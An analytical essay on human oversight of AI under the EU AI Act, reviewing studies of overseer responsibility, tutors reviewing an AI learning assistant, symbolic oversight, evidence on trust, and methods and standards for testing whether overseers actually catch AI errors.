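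Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also decided faster and more accurately in the earlier rounds, which is unsurprising because the AI had already made the right choice for them. Responsibility, accuracy and speed did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, and warn against leaving pseudo-choices just to make overseers feel responsible.

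In the last round, no available action could have prevented the crash, so on the 2024 definition participants lacked the causal power to be responsible for it, however many options they had. Those with a choice still felt more responsible. Feeling responsible is therefore poor evidence that an overseer has any real power. The measure was also crude because it was only agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", which some people may have read as being about cause rather than blame.

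The workshops and the drone experiment were both brief, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. Each week, the tutors had to review at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and comment on how it should have behaved. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students during the course. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

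The workload was manageable and the tutors had plenty of freedom, but they found the task repetitive and felt cut off from the students. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors also doubted that their comments had any effect.

In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, send messages to students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer. The tutors particularly valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing feature, which created a sense of community. Ratings of mastery rose for all but one tutor. But the tutors' doubts about impact persisted because they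 could not see their later comments changing the assistant's behaviour.

The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and seen it the opposite way in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because the teaching team, the deployer or the provider has to decide what the assistant should do. The same difficulty arose with fairness in hiring.

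Samples of eight or twelve people can show that a problem occurs and how it comes about, but not how common it is. The tutor study also cannot show how much each change helped, because all six were introduced at once, there was no comparison group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks at the end of a busy semester. The tutors' ratings did not always match their comments. They praised the sharing feature, but all except one rated the task as equally or less sociable than before.

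Faas and colleagues call poor work design "a failure mode of oversight". The studies make this plausible, because bored overseers who see no point in their work have little reason to look closely. But neither the workshops nor the tutor study measured missed faults, so the claim that unsatisfying work leads to more harm is still an inference.

### What should oversight be for?

The tutors' uncertainty about their goal also exists in the law. The In-Mind article criticizes the AI Act for focusing too much on risk, which seems inconsistent with the article's authors' other work. Langer and Baum co-wrote the 2024 paper, which treats risk reduction as the main objective of oversight, and Laux joined them on the 2026 framework, which includes risk reduction in the definition of oversight.

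The positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Sterz and colleagues write that their account could be adapted to other objectives, such as accountability or human autonomy, and they see no inherent conflict between these and risk reduction. The four conditions also suit the purposes the In-Mind article wants to add, transparency and contestability (the ability of affected people to challenge a decision). The article warns that patients may trust DocBot more because they assume a doctor can explain or change its diagnosis, even when the doctor can do neither. Such a doctor lacks two of the four conditions, the epistemic access needed to explain the diagnosis and the causal power needed to change it.

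Contestability can also reduce the risks Article 14 covers, which include risks to fundamental rights. For example, a rejected applicant who can get a recruiter to reconsider has some protection against discrimination. The Act also addresses transparency in Article 86, which gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. But it does not make the overseer responsible for giving that explanation, so the criticism applies more to Article 14 than to the Act as a whole.

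The purposes can still conflict. Suppose every patient asked a doctor to reconsider DocBot's diagnosis, and the doctor replaced it whenever she disagreed with it. The process would be highly contestable but, as the earlier calculation showed, less accurate than DocBot alone. The purposes also compete for time. For example, a recruiter who spends an hour explaining rejections has an hour less to check rankings.

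The In-Mind article sensibly advises settling the purpose of oversight in each setting, but its case for a broader purpose than reducing risk needs more evidence. The evidence that overseers reduce risk is weak, but that does not show that they make decisions more transparent or easier to contest. A deployer that claims those benefits should have to show that its overseers explain decisions accurately and reverse wrong ones when people complain.

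## Symbolic oversight and how to test for it

Patients can rarely check whether a hospital's overseers do anything useful. In the In-Mind article, Langer, Baum and Laux illustrate this with two imaginary hospitals that use DocBot to plan treatments. AutoMedica carries out DocBot's plans automatically, whereas doctors at BetterTogether review the plans and may change them. Langer and his co-authors ask which hospital readers would trust more. Many would presumably choose BetterTogether, but they could not tell from outside whether its doctors improve the plans, simply approve them or make them worse.

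### Misplaced trust and misplaced blame

Patients may expect a doctor to catch DocBot's errors, consider their individual circumstances, explain the plan, listen to objections and answer for mistakes. All of these expectations can be wrong. A doctor may be unable to explain a plan, change it or tell whether it is good, and approving a plan does not make it more accurate. A doctor's presence may also reassure people simply because it makes the process feel familiar. The authors compare this to the picture of a credit card that appears on the screen when someone pays with a phone.

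*TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the EU institutions' privacy authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a real case of symbolic oversight. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it could not change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

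Reassuring people serves one of the AI Act's aims, promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI (Recital 1). In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) explained that regulators value trust as an end in itself because people are more likely to use a technology they trust. But if the oversight is ineffective, Laux argued, their trust is misplaced and may harm them. For example, a patient at BetterTogether might forgo a second opinion they would have sought at AutoMedica. Symbolic oversight would then be worse than none, even if the doctors never changed a plan.

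Laux's remedy is "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can remove officials and courts can overturn their decisions, so citizens do not have to assume that officials are competent or honest. Laux applies this to overseers, who may also lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In a public hospital, these principles might require doctors to give reasons for approving a plan, decide difficult cases together and answer to a body that can overturn their decisions.

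These principles would make failures easier to discover, but a hospital could also follow them only symbolically. Two doctors can approve a plan without checking it as easily as one can, and nobody has to read the reasons they write down.

Overseers can also suffer from symbolic oversight. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. They protect the technology from blame much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver from the force of a crash. A doctor who has to approve treatment plans without time to read them is in this position. On Sterz and colleagues' account, such a doctor lacks the knowledge that moral responsibility requires, but an injured patient or a hospital manager may still blame the doctor.

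The EDPS warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It also points out that operators may not dare to override an output in case the system turns out to be right. This fear of blame can make oversight symbolic even when the overseer is capable.

### How strong is the evidence that a human presence raises trust?

The In-Mind article claims there is "strong evidence" that adding a human can make people more willing to adopt AI, and contrasts this with the limited evidence that overseers reduce risk. One of the two works it cites is a 2021 review by Langer and Richard Landers of research on how workers and outside observers react when AI makes decisions or helps people make them. Langer, Baum and Laux cite the review for the finding that people feel more comfortable when a human takes part, and for the common belief that humans are better at tasks involving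 personal contact or subjective judgment. A review is a good basis for such a claim, but this one is mainly about work and appeared before ChatGPT.

The other work is a poor fit for the claim. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same answers to four medical questions, on topics such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. They told some participants that the answers came from a doctor, others that they came from an AI, and others that they came from both together.

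In the first of two experiments, participants rated answers slightly more reliable and empathetic when they were labelled as a doctor's than when they were labelled as an AI's, with differences of just under 0.3 standard deviations. The combined label did no better than the AI label on either measure. The second experiment, with a sample representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, showed the same pattern. Its combined label described an AI chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented, which is close to what BetterTogether offers. Participants were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label than advice with the doctor's label. Only the combined label was accurate, because all participants read ChatGPT answers that a doctor had edited and checked.

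In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 experiment with 1,276 adults, participants rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administration. This does not directly support the result above, because the experiment compared doctors who used AI with doctors who did not, and never tested AI without a doctor. A doctor's involvement could still increase trust in AI, even though using AI lowers trust in the doctor.

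Human oversight may not make decisions seem fairer either. In a 2023 study of loan decisions, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues found that explanations and the option to contest a decision made the decisions seem fairer to people, but found no evidence that human oversight did. People may care more about what they can do about a decision than about whether a human was present when the system made it.

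However, Reis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when they were assured that humans would remain the decision-makers. Readers can't tell who makes the decisions from a label that merely mentions a doctor, which may explain some of the disagreement between the findings.

Langer, Baum and Laux write that adding a human "can" increase acceptance, but the evidence is mixed, at least for medical advice. This also makes their warning about misplaced trust less pressing, since symbolic oversight cannot mislead patients who give it no credit. But it can also mislead deployers, who the EDPS notes may assume that their operators will catch every anomaly, though deployers, unlike patients, are in a position to check.

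### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe possible ways to carry out such a check, ranging from checklists to empirical tests, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a paper written for a workshop on AI governance. Veronika Lazar works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

A checklist gives an auditor items from Article 14 to tick off. Langer and colleagues give as examples that someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, that the overseer has enough training to understand what the system can and cannot do, and that there is a stop button. This approach is cheap and resembles existing audits. But a recruiter could satisfy all three items and still approve every ranking without reading it, and the auditor would then certify symbolic oversight. A longer list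 would not necessarily help. Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding requirements indefinitely, for example on an overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override outputs correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as different kinds of explanation, to find out which works best. These tests provide direct evidence of effectiveness, but they require people who can plan them and interpret the results. The results may not hold in another setting, and a software update or staff change may make them outdated. The final version of the paper, *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2026), identifies when to update the tests as one of the main complications.

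Both methods are hard to apply when nobody can establish the right answer, as with fairness, where a system cannot satisfy every definition at once. An auditor would also have to decide what counts as understanding a system's limitations or being aware of automation bias, and how to measure each.

Langer and colleagues expect the uncertainty created by vague requirements to weigh most on small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department, some of which may hold back from using AI. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could also count as compliant. A firm could set up the cheapest oversight and later justify it to an auditor as the best possible option.

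Psychologists are also tempted to explain their results after the fact, so many register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, as Reis and colleagues did. Deployers could likewise state before a test which faults their overseers should catch, how often they should catch them and how many false alarms are acceptable.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist's results are not clear enough. That would save money, but it would miss the worst cases, such as the recruiter who approves everything, because they clearly pass the checklist and so would not be tested. It would be safer to require tests wherever a missed fault could do serious harm, and to test a random sample of the remaining systems.

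### How large a test would have to be

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, gives an idea of the cost. Suppose an overseer sees 40 faulty outputs and flags 32 of them, a hit rate of 80%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percentage points either way, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. Halving the margin would take four times as many faults.

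If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the overseer has to review about 4,000 outputs to encounter 40 faults, which takes 67 hours at one minute per output. Someone else also has to establish which outputs were faulty, without relying on the overseer or the AI. Ten overseers could share the work, but each would see only about four faults, too few to distinguish a good overseer from a bad one.

Planting known faults makes the test much shorter. With 40 planted faults among 400 outputs, the overseer needs less than seven hours to review them all, and the researchers know the right answers in advance. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

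Planting faults can change how overseers behave. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so an overseer who sees a fault in every tenth output may be more alert than one who sees a fault in every hundredth. Overseers who know about the test may also flag more outputs than usual. In either case, the measured hit rate would be higher than the rate in normal work.

The shorter test also measures the false alarm rate less precisely. The break-even rate for a 99% accurate DocBot was 0.8%, or about three false alarms among the short test's 360 correct outputs. An overseer could easily have one or five by chance, so the test could not show whether the oversight was worth having. The same rate would produce about 32 false alarms among the long test's 3,960 correct outputs.

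A sensible compromise might be to use planted faults to measure hits and records from everyday work to measure false alarms. Someone would still have to check whether the recorded outputs that overseers rejected were correct.

### What standards and official guidance require

The harmonised standards will largely determine whether providers have to run any such test, since following them creates a presumption of compliance. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write these standards, adopted emergency measures in October 2025 to have the key ones ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a request for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The others were still in development.

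In December 2025, one draft standard covered human oversight, logging and transparency, according to a non-binding guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and invited comments until 7 October.

The table of contents from DIN includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias", directly after one on awareness of it. This goes beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness, and resembles the test that Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed but expected standards bodies to resist. But both clauses and the section after them begin on the same page, which leaves little room for detail. It is unclear from the heading whether the test must involve real overseers or what result would count as a pass. No heading mentions under-reliance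 or evidence that oversight reduces harm, although a broader clause, such as the one on reviewing oversight assignments, could cover them.

The draft is aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the British standards body BSI's page on it, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. This mostly means providers. A provider can test its software on volunteers, but the deployer controls the workload, so good results before the sale would not guarantee effective oversight afterwards.

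The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105 (*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, 2025), is even less likely to require evidence. It reached the public enquiry stage on 24 November 2025. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, so organisations could follow it without having to prove that their overseers catch errors.

The European Commission's guidance has so far concentrated on which systems are high-risk. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, are not binding and leave compliance with the requirements to later guidelines. But they remove one incentive for symbolic oversight because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk. EU data protection law has been weaker on this point because its restrictions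 apply to "solely" automated decisions. Laux reports the criticism that firms might escape them by adding a person who rubber-stamps the output.

Among official bodies, the EDPS comes closest to Langer's position. It defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", such as preventing harm, and distinguishes meaningful oversight from a "symbolic gesture". It also warns that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. But the EDPS paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a provider could not be penalised for ignoring its definition.

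According to Laux, the European Parliament proposed during the negotiations on the AI Act that overseers should not interfere with a system if this would increase the risks or impair its performance. The final Article 14 contains no such limit, but the standards could still take up the idea. If they required providers to measure false alarms as well as hits, providers would at least see when interference does more harm than good.
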